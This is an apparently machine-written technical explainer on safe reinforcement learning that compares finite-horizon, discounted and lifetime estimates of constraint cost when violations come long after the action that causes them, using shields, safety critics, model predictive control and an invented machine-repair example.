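# Discounted and finite-horizon estimates of constraint cost when violations come long after the action

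## Three ways to put a number on a violation that comes late

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task well while keeping the harm it causes below a set limit. The agent may be a robot, a controller in a chemical plant or a language model that operates a computer. To train or supervise it, designers need to estimate how much harm a candidate action will cause. This is fairly easy when the harm is immediate, but often it comes later. A speeding car may hit a pedestrian some time after it was too late to brake, and a badly repaired machine may run for months before it fails. For such cases, designers mostly use one of two numbers. A finite-horizon estimate counts violations within a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. A discounted estimate counts all future violations but gives later ones less weight. Designers can judge both against a third number, the probability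 that a violation ever happens.

### The constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it observes a *state* (such as a car's position and speed), takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A model with this property is called a Markov decision process. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

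A constrained Markov decision process adds a second stream of numbers. At every step the environment also records a *constraint cost*, often 1 for a *violation*, meaning entry into a state that the designer has declared unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its standard discounted form, which appears for instance in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), is

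$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le b .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows π. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward or cost by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The *limit* $b$ is the largest expected cost the designer will accept. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost at or below $b$.

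The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents a version of this formula in which cost has its own discount factor and horizon, which can differ from the reward's. In many tasks, the limit applies to the undiscounted total cost over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), even when the algorithm uses discounted sums. The two totals can differ greatly, so a limit is meaningful only if we know which one it applies to. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted total of 1,000 but, with γ = 0.99, a discounted total of just under 100.

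The limit also applies to an average over episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) illustrates this with a limit of 25 on expected episode cost. A policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It satisfies the constraint even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

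The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation and maximise the result. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected to this using the example of a chemical plant that explodes if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion that could kill people on the same scale. They also pointed out that although a large enough penalty will generally make the agent avoid dangerous states, the designer still won't know how likely the agent is to enter one.

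Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, have since made the same case for deep learning as a whole. A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the task and the requirement, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product, so finding the coefficient that yields the desired level takes trial and error. In their illustration, it took seven full training runs to find the right penalty for a network that had to shed half its parameters. Sometimes no coefficient works. Suppose the task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while sin *x* must stay at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is *x* = arcsin ε, but no coefficient *c* makes this the minimiser of cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. Every *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and every *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which satisfies it at the worst possible value of the objective.

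Delay makes the penalty harder still to choose. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large it must be to guarantee that the best policy avoids violations in a deterministic environment. If a violation follows an unsafe action within $H^*$ steps, and the agent pays a penalty $C$ at every step from the violation onwards, it suffices that

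$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.11 when the violation comes within 10 steps and about 151 when it may take 500. A designer who fixes the penalty in advance has to know the delay in advance too.

Most algorithms for the constrained problem combine reward and cost at some point, but they let the weight on cost change. In the Lagrangian method, which textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) present as often the most practical option, this weight is a multiplier that rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a version of this method to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. For a fixed weight, keeping cost separate from reward may make no difference to the result.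 Geibel and Wysotzki observed that when reward and risk share a discount factor, weighting the two gives the same optimal policies as a suitable negative reward. The separation does give the designer a distinct number to compare with a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a penalty may be more suitable when the designer is only expressing a preference.

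### The three estimates

Let *U* be the set of unsafe states, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the state $s_t$ is in *U* and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in a state *s* outside *U* and then follows policy π. Each of the three estimates summarizes the possible futures in one number.

**Finite-horizon risk** is the probability of at least one violation within the next *H* steps:

$$R_H^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ 1\le t\le H\ \big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\big).$$

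A finite-horizon estimate counts in full every violation through step *H*, the look-ahead horizon, and leaves out any later ones.

**Discounted cost** is the expected sum of all future constraint costs, each multiplied by γ to the power of its delay:

$$C_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

No violation is too late to enter this sum, though its contribution shrinks with every step of delay.

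**Lifetime risk** is the probability that a violation ever occurs:

$$L^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\ge 1\ \big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\big).$$

It has neither a cut-off nor a discount, so a violation counts the same whenever it comes.

Finite-horizon risk and lifetime risk are probabilities, whereas discounted cost is a weighted sum that can exceed 1 if the agent can violate the constraint repeatedly. Even without discounting, repeated violations make the expected count larger than the probability of any violation. If one run in ten contains three violations and the rest contain none, the expected count is 0.3 and the probability of any violation is 0.1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule that, over a fixed number of steps, the probability of at least one violation never exceeds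 the expected undiscounted count. Limiting that count is therefore a conservative way to impose the same limit on the probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki proved that if the process ends at the first violation, as when a crash ends the drive, lifetime risk equals the expected sum of the 0/1 costs with γ set to 1. Lowering γ below 1 cannot increase this sum, so discounted cost is at most lifetime risk. In their grid-world experiment, they trained the agent on discounted risk but used undiscounted risk to check the limit. This produced the same policy as using undiscounted risk for both. The nearest dangerous cell in that grid was never more than five moves away, so the result can't be assumed to hold for long delays.

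All three estimates are in current use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses finite-horizon risk, while *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also targets lifetime risk, and trains a backup policy under a rule that assigns every violating run the same cost, however late the violation. The estimates also depend on the policy assumed after the action. Brorholt and colleagues assume the safest available continuation, and Goodall and Belardinelli assume their backup policy takes over. Both assumptions make a risky action look better than it would if the agent carried on as before.

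An *irrecoverable state* is one in which no violation has happened yet but every course of action leads to one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not hit the pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They assume that the violation follows within a bounded number of steps, and any short look-ahead relies on that assumption. A *shield* checks the action an agent proposes and replaces it if the estimated risk is too high.

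A *rollout* is a simulated continuation of the agent's behaviour from a given state. The share of many *H*-step rollouts that contain a violation approximates finite-horizon risk. A *safety critic* is a learned function that predicts future constraint cost or violation probability from a state and often an action; *Learning to be Safe* (2020) has an early example. Critics usually learn by *bootstrapping*, in which the estimate for one state is trained on the current estimate for the next state. In *MESA* (2021), the training target is the cost observed now plus, if no violation has occurred, γ times the critic's prediction for the next step. The critic's estimate can therefore reflect violations that come long after any rollout would end. *MESA* calls the critic's output a "discounted future probability", so readers may mistake a weighted sum for the probability of a violation.

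### The repair example

An invented example helps compare the three estimates. An agent in a factory must repair a worn machine and can choose a quick repair or a full one. The quick repair earns more reward because it puts the machine back to work sooner. After a quick repair, the machine has a 0.2 probability of failing exactly *D* steps later, and nothing done in between can prevent the failure. After a full repair, it never fails. A failure is a violation with a cost of 1, and it ends the process. The designer sets a limit of 0.05 and forbids any repair whose estimated cost is higher.

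We can think of the 0.2 as the chance that a quick repair leaves a hidden flaw. A flawed machine is in an irrecoverable state from the moment of the repair, although it runs exactly like a sound one until step *D*. The example leaves the delay *D* open so that it can be varied. The probabilities are known exactly and the agent's later behaviour makes no difference, so any disagreement between the estimates comes from their definitions, not from poor data or faulty learning.

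### Three kinds of delay

People speak of delayed harm in at least three situations. The repair example illustrates one of them, in which the harm itself occurs late: the action is followed by a stretch of normal operation, and then by the violation. The following sections are mainly about this situation because the choice between a cut-off and a discount matters most directly here.

Harm may also occur early but be discovered late. An agent that publishes a customer's private records does the damage immediately, even if an auditor only discovers it three months later. Until the audit, the data show a cost of 0 for a step that should have a cost of 1. Once someone enters the cost at the step where the harm occurred, even a short horizon covers it. If they enter it at the date of the audit instead, both estimates treat the early harm as a late one.

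Harm can also build up gradually. Geibel and Wysotzki studied a feed tank whose level at each step is the previous level plus inflow minus outflow, scaled by the size of the tank. No single action makes the tank overflow, and for most of the time the controller can still open the outlet. The danger depends on the running total, so the agent needs to observe the level or remember what it has done. A controller that remembers keeping the outflow at zero for many steps can infer that an overflow has become more likely. For limits on accumulated cost, Wachi and colleagues describe a similar way to track the total, using a remaining safety budget that starts at the limit. After each step, one subtracts the cost just incurred and divides the remainder by γ. With γ = 1, a limit of 25 leaves 5 after costs of 20.

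Gradual harm can turn into late harm partway through. Goodall and Belardinelli mention a submarine that fails to resurface and runs out of oxygen. At first, each minute under water uses a little oxygen, which the submarine can replace by surfacing. Once too little is left for the ascent, the submarine is in an irrecoverable state, though the crew may keep breathing normally for some time before the violation.

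## Why a finite look-ahead misses late violations

A designer can turn finite-horizon risk into a simple rule by putting a limit on it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule called *bounded safety*. A run satisfies it if no state from now through step *n* is unsafe. A state satisfies it at level Δ if runs of this kind have a probability of at least 1 − Δ. If we write *H* for *n*, an action taken in a state that is not itself unsafe passes when

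$$R_H^{\pi}(s,a)\le\Delta .$$

In the experiments, Δ is 0.1. The shield simulates 512 rollouts from the current state and allows a margin of 0.09 for estimation error, so it accepts an action only if at least 99% of the rollouts are free of violations. At most five rollouts can contain a violation.

### The edge of the window

In the repair example, a quick repair has a 0.2 probability of causing a failure exactly *D* steps later. Its finite-horizon risk is therefore

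$$R_H(\text{quick})=\begin{cases}0.2 & \text{if } D\le H,\\ 0 & \text{if } D>H.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the designer sets *H* to 30 and keeps the limit at 0.05. If the failure comes at step 30, the estimate is 0.2 and the rule forbids the quick repair. If it comes at step 31, the estimate is 0, the same as for the full repair, and the agent takes the quick one because it earns more. The quick repair's lifetime risk is 0.2 in both cases. Even a shield that ran a million perfect 30-step rollouts would miss the later failure, because each rollout ends before step 31.

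For any horizon *H* the designer picks, the estimate misses a violation that comes *H* + 1 steps after the action. If the designer knows the delay *D*, setting *H* equal to *D* makes the estimate exact. But the estimate can miss violations when the delay is unknown or has no upper bound.

Real delays vary, so a finite look-ahead can count part of the cost rather than all or none of it. If the 0.2 were spread evenly over steps 1 to 100, a 30-step estimate would be 0.06, far too low but still above the limit. A 20-step estimate would be 0.04, and the quick repair would pass.

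### Why checking again may not help

A shield repeats its check at every step, so a late failure eventually enters the window, but by then it may be too late to prevent. Suppose *D* is 100 and *H* is 30. The checks at steps 0 to 69 all return 0. At step 70 the window reaches step 100 and the estimate jumps to 0.2. The shield now rejects whatever the agent proposes, but every alternative carries the same risk, because nothing done after the repair, 70 steps earlier, can prevent the failure.

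The same warning would be useful if the damage were still reversible. Suppose a mechanic could remove the flaw at any time up to step 80. An alarm at step 70 would then leave ten steps to spare, although the failure still comes 100 steps after the repair. In general, let *m* be the last step at which some action can still prevent a violation at step *D*. The violation enters the window at step *D* − *H*, and this is early enough only if

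$$H\ge D-m .$$

The interval that matters therefore runs from the last chance to prevent the violation to the violation itself. The time since the original mistake matters only if that mistake was also the last chance, as in the repair example. The same condition applies to estimates that assume the safest possible continuation. These estimates stay at 0 while the violation can still be prevented, so the check at step *m* is decisive, and its window must extend to step *D*.

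Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the problem with a robot that looks ahead two cells in a room with two vats of acid. The robot can avoid the first vat because it can still turn away when the acid is two cells off. The second vat is at the end of a conveyor belt. When the robot steps onto the belt, no acid is within two cells, and by the time the acid comes into range, the belt is carrying the robot towards it. The two vats are equally dangerous, but the robot's last chance to avoid the second one comes much earlier.

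A car is more like the robot at the first vat. Thomas and colleagues point out that a driver never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. The driver need not plan for a pedestrian a kilometre away, because the car can brake later. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, in steps of a tenth of a second. From 10 metres per second, the car needs ten steps and roughly five metres to stop. A two-step look-ahead covers only two metres at that speed, so it does not detect the coming collision when the car is four metres from an obstacle and can no longer avoid it.

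### Assuming a bound on the delay

Thomas and colleagues explicitly assume that there is a number *H*\* such that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within *H*\* steps, whatever the agent does. This rules out irrecoverable states from which a violation can take arbitrarily long to occur. The braking car satisfies the assumption, and so does the repair example if every flawed machine fails at the same step *D*. If there is no limit on how long a flawed machine can take to fail, no *H*\* exists.

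Given the assumption, a planner with a perfect model and a long enough horizon can recognise irrecoverable states as well as violations. The assumption also leads to the penalty condition quoted in the previous section. The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect the maximum reward for *H*\* steps before it starts to pay *C* at every step, which gives a discounted total of

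$$\frac{r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max}+C)}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, so its total is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ even if it receives the minimum reward at every step. The optimal policy will prefer the safe action if the total after an unsafe action is smaller than this bound. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by 1 − γ and solving for *C* gives the condition on *C*.

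With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, as before, the condition requires *C* to exceed about 1.7 for *H*\* = 100 and about 23,000 for *H*\* = 1,000. The penalty recurs at every step, so for *H*\* = 1,000 its discounted total is about 2.3 million, while the discounted reward for a perfect run is at most 100. A value network would have to fit both numbers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a smaller penalty is enough in tasks where safe and unsafe behaviour earn similar rewards.

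The proof covers deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for random ones. They call an action *p*-irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards leaves a violation probability of at least *p*, and they assume that after such an action a violation occurs within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. The quick repair is 0.2-irrecoverable, and *q* can be 0.2 once *H* reaches *D*. But *q* can't exceed *p*, so with rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the inequality they derive. The bound has to allow for a "safe" action with a violation probability just under *p*, where any violation comes immediately. Discounting makes this action look worse than one whose violation comes *H* steps later, and a larger *C* widens the gap. They ran no experiments on random environments.

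Thomas and colleagues' 2021 experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended if the robot committed a violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm learned several models of the robot's motion and used them to generate short rollouts from states the robot had already visited. It then trained the policy on 10% real data and 90% data from these rollouts. The researchers tried rollouts of 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used 10 throughout. Over five training runs per method, their agent earned similar or higher rewards than several safe methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of the violations. They report these results as curves rather than totals. Raising *C* reduced violations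 further but slowed learning.

These results support using a short look-ahead when violations soon follow the actions that cause them. A robot that has lost its balance soon hits the ground, so *H*\* is probably small in all four tasks. The competing methods also discounted later violations heavily. Their safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, at which a violation five steps away keeps at most 8% of its weight. The 10-step limit was not a strict cut-off, because the algorithm also trained a value function by bootstrapping.

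### Why the horizon cannot simply grow

The obvious remedy is a larger *H*, but one obstacle is the computation needed for the search. Bounded Prescience Shielding, a 2021 method for Atari games, uses a simulator to search for a safe path and in the worst case must try every path of length *H*. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the computation as substantial even at *H* = 5. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 action sequences of length 5 and 10^15 of length 15.

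Sampling avoids this explosion. Instead of searching all paths, a shield can estimate the risk from random rollouts of the agent's own policy. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, with a perfect simulator, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of rollouts is

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With 1,060 rollouts, the error is at most 0.05 with 99% confidence. That number doesn't depend on the horizon, so a longer look-ahead needs longer rollouts but no more of them. Sampling tests only the agent's current policy, so it doesn't establish whether another policy could avoid the violation.

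A perfect simulator is rare, and an error in a learned model grows with the horizon. The model predicts the next state, then takes its own prediction as the starting point for the one after. Small mistakes accumulate, and they can lead the model into situations that its training data never covered. Goodall and Belardinelli measure the error of a single step by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. If this distance is at most α at every state, the predicted and real distributions can differ by up to α*t* after *t* steps. Their theorem for learned models therefore requires

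$$\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{n},$$

along with four times as many rollouts as before. For an overall error of 0.05, the model may be off by 0.005 per step if it looks 10 steps ahead, but only by 0.00005 if it looks 1,000 steps ahead.

The tolerance has to shrink as the number of steps grows. For example, if a machine never fails but a model gives it a 0.00005 chance of failing at each step, the model predicts a failure within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.049. That is nearly all of the permitted error, before any sampling error is added. The constant in the theorem is therefore too large by about a factor of two, but the tolerance still has to fall in proportion to 1/*n*.

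Greater accuracy also takes more data. For environments with a finite number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how often an agent must try each action in a state to guarantee a given α. The number grows with 1/α², so a horizon ten times as long needs a hundred times as much data. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, their formula gives about 5 million trials of each action for a 10-step horizon and about 500 million for a 100-step one, again for an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence. These are worst-case guarantees, and a useful model may need far less. Goodall and Belardinelli say that assuming a small error at every state is a strong assumption, and suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. In practice, they limited their simulated rollouts to 15 steps and used a safety critic to extend the check to 30.

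### Plans that end in a safe set

Control engineers have long dealt with the same problem in *model predictive control*. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. Even if every plan satisfies the safety constraints within its window, the controller may reach a state from which no plan can satisfy them.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a state. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the constraint over the current window. It is *endlessly feasible* if, in addition, every policy that passes this check leads to another initially feasible state, and so on forever. The definition covers every passing policy because several may pass, and the agent will choose the one with the highest reward. In their example, a car follows another and has to keep a positive distance only at the next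 time step. If the car is going much too fast, its state is initially feasible because it won't collide within one step, but not endlessly feasible because it will reach a point where even full braking cannot prevent a crash.

Yang and colleagues prove that weakening the constraint, for example by shortening the window, lets at least as many states pass the check but never makes more states endlessly feasible. The endlessly feasible set usually shrinks. A short horizon therefore accepts states from which a violation is already unavoidable, and it lets the agent miss the chance to avoid a violation from others. In their braking simulation, a two-step window allowed crashes from some positions where earlier braking would have prevented them, while a ten-step window came close to the ideal.

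The standard solution is to require each plan to end in a *control-invariant set*, a set of permitted states from each of which some action leads back into the set. A car parked on an empty private road is in such a set because it can stay parked. After carrying out the first action of its plan, the controller can keep the rest and add one action that stays in the set, which gives it another valid plan of the same length. It can repeat this after every action, so a 15-step plan can guarantee safety forever.

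In the repair example, the safe set would consist of machines without a hidden flaw. A machine ends up in this set with probability 0.8 after a quick repair and probability 1 after a full repair. A designer who demands at least 0.95 would rule out the quick repair whatever the value of *D*. The designer must still know which machines will never fail, and that a quick repair leaves one in five outside this group.

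A look-ahead that is too short leads to violations without the terminal condition and to worse performance with it, because the agent then has to behave cautiously enough to reach the safe set in time. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, measured this trade-off on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. They ran each controller from 400 starting positions. With a window of 15 steps, or 75 milliseconds, the controller without a terminal condition hit an obstacle or a joint limit in almost 70% of the runs. A controller whose plans all had to end at rest never failed at any horizon tested. But it had to move slowly enough to stop by the end of each plan, and even with 45 steps its task cost (a measure of distance from the target and of effort) was more than 30% above the optimum.

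Larger safe sets allow faster movement, but they are hard to find. Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the set of states from which the arm can still come to rest within 45 steps. Controllers that used this set had a surplus cost of only about 15 to 18%. The best of them, which could also abort the task and stop the arm, failed in fewer than 2% of runs when the safety margin was above 30%. This performance is good but not guaranteed, because the exact control-invariant sets are unknown for most robots, and a learned approximation may contain states from which the robot cannot stay inside the set. Shrinking the set does not necessarily fix this, because a subset of an invariant set need not be invariant.

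Other ways of using a safe set take less computation. *Model predictive shielding* keeps a backup policy that tries to reach a small set known to be safe, and simulates it before each action. If the backup would succeed from the next state, the agent may go ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies this idea with a learned model, and counts a state as recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system into the invariant set within *N* steps without leaving the permitted region. The simulation may have to be long, but no further prediction is needed once the system reaches that set. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) instead does the heavy computation in advance, training networks on precomputed examples of which states still allow a safe continuation.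 The robot's controller then uses the trained network while driving. In Derajić's simulations and hardware tests, this prevented collisions better than rules based on distance alone, especially when the planning horizon was short.

All of these methods require a model of how the system behaves, and when the model is learned, the designer also needs a bound on its errors. The proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) assumes a controller that keeps the system in the terminal set despite these errors, a cap on the model's uncertainty at the end of the plan, and a valid initial plan. Moving obstacles make it harder to identify irrecoverable states, which roboticists such as Fraichard call *inevitable collision states*. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that identifying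 them exactly requires knowing how the obstacles will move for all time. Even a stationary car can be hit by another one. Designers therefore have to settle for assumptions, such as a maximum speed for pedestrians, or for a weaker guarantee, such as that the robot will be at rest when any collision happens.

### When a finite horizon is the right choice

A finite horizon works well when the designer can bound the time between the last chance to prevent a violation and the violation itself. For collisions, the designer can often calculate this bound from the agent's top speed and brakes. The calculation should assume the worst conditions in which the agent will operate, since a car needs a much longer horizon on ice than on a dry road.

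A finite look-ahead is also the right choice when the task ends. If a factory scraps its machines 500 steps after a repair, a look-ahead of 500 steps from the repair covers every failure that can occur, and finite-horizon risk equals lifetime risk. Discounting would only distort the estimate, because a failure at step 499 does as much damage as one at step 5. The same holds for a delivery robot that returns to its charging station every evening, provided the day's work leaves nothing behind that can cause harm later.

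Sometimes the designer cares only about a fixed period. An operator may want to know the probability that a pump will fail before the next inspection, when an engineer will decide afresh. Finite-horizon risk is this probability, which the operator can compare with failure records. However, the inspection must be able to find and repair the flaw. If a flawed pump looks like a sound one, the engineer will have no better information than the operator had. A limit on the risk in one period also does not cap the total risk, which can add up over many periods.

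Where none of these conditions holds, a short look-ahead can still help catch immediate dangers. A designer may reasonably prefer accurate predictions for the next ten steps to poor ones for the next thousand. But an estimate of 0 then means only that the model predicted no violation within ten steps. Preventing later harm takes a separate safeguard, such as a rule that requires full repairs.

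## How discounting counts late violations, and how much it shrinks them

A discounted cost has no cut-off, unlike a finite look-ahead, so it counts violations however late they come. With γ = 0.99, though, a violation 10,000 steps away adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to the estimate. In practice, a discounted estimate can therefore also miss late violations. How late a violation must be to be missed depends on γ, the cost limit and the violation's probability.

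### A recursion with no last step

Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted cost from state *s* onwards, including any cost in *s* itself. Along a single run, the sum is

$$c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2c_2+\dots=c_0+\gamma\,(c_1+\gamma c_2+\dots).$$

The bracket contains the same kind of sum, started one step later. In a Markov decision process the future depends only on the current state, so the expected value of the bracket is $V^{\pi}(s_1)$. This gives

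$$V^{\pi}(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where *s′* is the next state. The estimate for a state is the cost now plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The discounted cost of an action taken in a safe state is then γ times the average of $V^{\pi}$ over the states it can lead to. Nobody has to simulate a run to its end, because each estimate takes in the whole future through the estimate that follows it.

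With γ below 1, the recursion has a finite solution. If no cost exceeds 1, the discounted sum can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, a robot that scrapes a wall at every step forever would have an infinite total cost.

The solution is also unique. Suppose two bounded functions both satisfy the recursion, and let *d* be the largest difference between them in any state. When we subtract one recursion from the other, the current costs cancel, which leaves γ times an average of differences that are at most *d*. So *d* ≤ γ*d*, and since γ is below 1, *d* must be 0. This argument fails when γ = 1. For a sound machine that stays in the same state forever at no cost, the undiscounted equation is *V* = *V*, which any number satisfies. With γ = 0.99, the equation is *V* = 0.99*V*, and its only solution is 0.

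The same reasoning gives a way to compute the solution. One can start from any guess and apply the recursion repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which makes the recursion a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the passes converge to the one solution. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the error takes 459 passes with γ = 0.99 and 4,603 with γ = 0.999.

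The number of passes also determines how far into the future the estimate reaches. If all estimates start at 0, *k* passes include the costs of only *k* states along each run. If a flawed machine fails 500 steps after its repair, the estimate for the repair stays at 0 for the first 499 passes. Only the finished solution has unlimited reach, so a computation that stops early has a finite horizon. Safety critics apply the recursion to sampled experience instead of a known model, which adds further errors.

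The recursion holds only if the state also contains everything that affects the future. In the repair example, that includes the type of repair and how long ago it was done.

### One violation and a random clock

Suppose the process ends at the first violation, and let *N* be the step at which it happens, with *N* = ∞ if it never does. The only cost in the run is then a 1 at step *N*, so the discounted sum is γ^*N*, or 0 if there is no violation. The discounted cost of an action is the expected value of this number:

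$$C_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],\qquad \gamma^{\infty}=0 .$$

If a clock runs alongside the agent and stops at each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, it is still running at step *N* with probability γ^*N*. The discounted cost is then the probability that a violation happens before the clock stops. With γ = 0.99, the clock has about an even chance of lasting 69 steps.

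Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove this identity. Their safety requirement is a weighted average: for every *h*, they take the probability that the agent stays safe through step *h*, give it the weight (1−γ)γ^*h*, and require the total to be at least 1−δ. To show that this amounts to a limit of δ on discounted cost, they first note that a run can contain only one cost of 1. The probability of a violation by step *h* is therefore equal to the expected sum of the costs through step *h*. They then average over *h* and exchange the order of the sums:

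$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h}\mathbb{E}[c_t]
=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[c_t]\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}
=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[c_t].$$

The middle expression shows where the discount comes from. A cost at step *t* falls within every horizon of length *t* or more, and the weights of those horizons add up to γ^*t*. (The identity is exact when a horizon of length *h* includes step *h*, as it does in the proof. The paper's definition of an *h*-step segment stops one step earlier, which would multiply the result by γ.)

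The identity also connects the two kinds of estimate. In terms of finite-horizon risk,

$$C_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{H=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H}R_{H}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Choosing a horizon of 30 steps puts all the weight on *H* = 30, while choosing γ = 0.99 spreads it over every horizon. About 27% of the weight then falls on horizons of 30 steps or fewer, and less than 1% on horizons above 500. If violations can recur, the discounted cost becomes the expected number of violations within a horizon drawn at random with these weights.

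The discount factor γ sometimes matches a real stopping rate. If a factory scraps a random 1% of its remaining machines every day, then with daily steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of a repair is the probability that the machine fails while still in service. More often, designers choose γ to make learning stable, and it doesn't correspond to any real stopping rate.

Discounting can also make an estimate more cautious. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same identity to a desirable event, the agent's arrival in a safe set before any failure. The estimate is cautious because discounting makes late arrivals look less likely than they are, whereas discounting violations understates the probability of late harm.

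### What an estimate of exactly zero guarantees

In a deterministic environment, a given policy leads from each state to a single future, so there is nothing to average and the discounted cost of a run that ends at its first violation is just γ^*N*. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity under the name *constraint decay function*. It is 1 in a state that already violates the constraint and shrinks towards 0 as the violation moves further away. Its recursion is

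$$F^{\pi}(s)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,F^{\pi}(s').$$

The factor 1−*c*(*s*) sets the future term to zero once a violation has happened, so later violations add nothing. If a car starts speeding in ten steps and never stops, its ordinary discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is about 90, whereas its constraint decay function is about 0.90.

A designer can convert the function's value back into a delay. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.5 means a violation in about 69 steps. This doesn't work in a random environment, where 0.5 might also mean an even chance of an immediate violation and no risk afterwards. In their 2026 tutorial, Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between the constraint decay function and the safety critic, which is meant for random systems.

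A discounted sum of exactly 0 means that no violation happens at any delay, because every cost *c*ₜ is zero or positive and its weight γ^*t* is never 0. In a random environment, an expected value of 0 means that the probability of ever having a violation is 0. This is true for any γ between 0 and 1, even when discounting is heavy. A finite-horizon risk of 0 rules out violations only in the next *H* steps.

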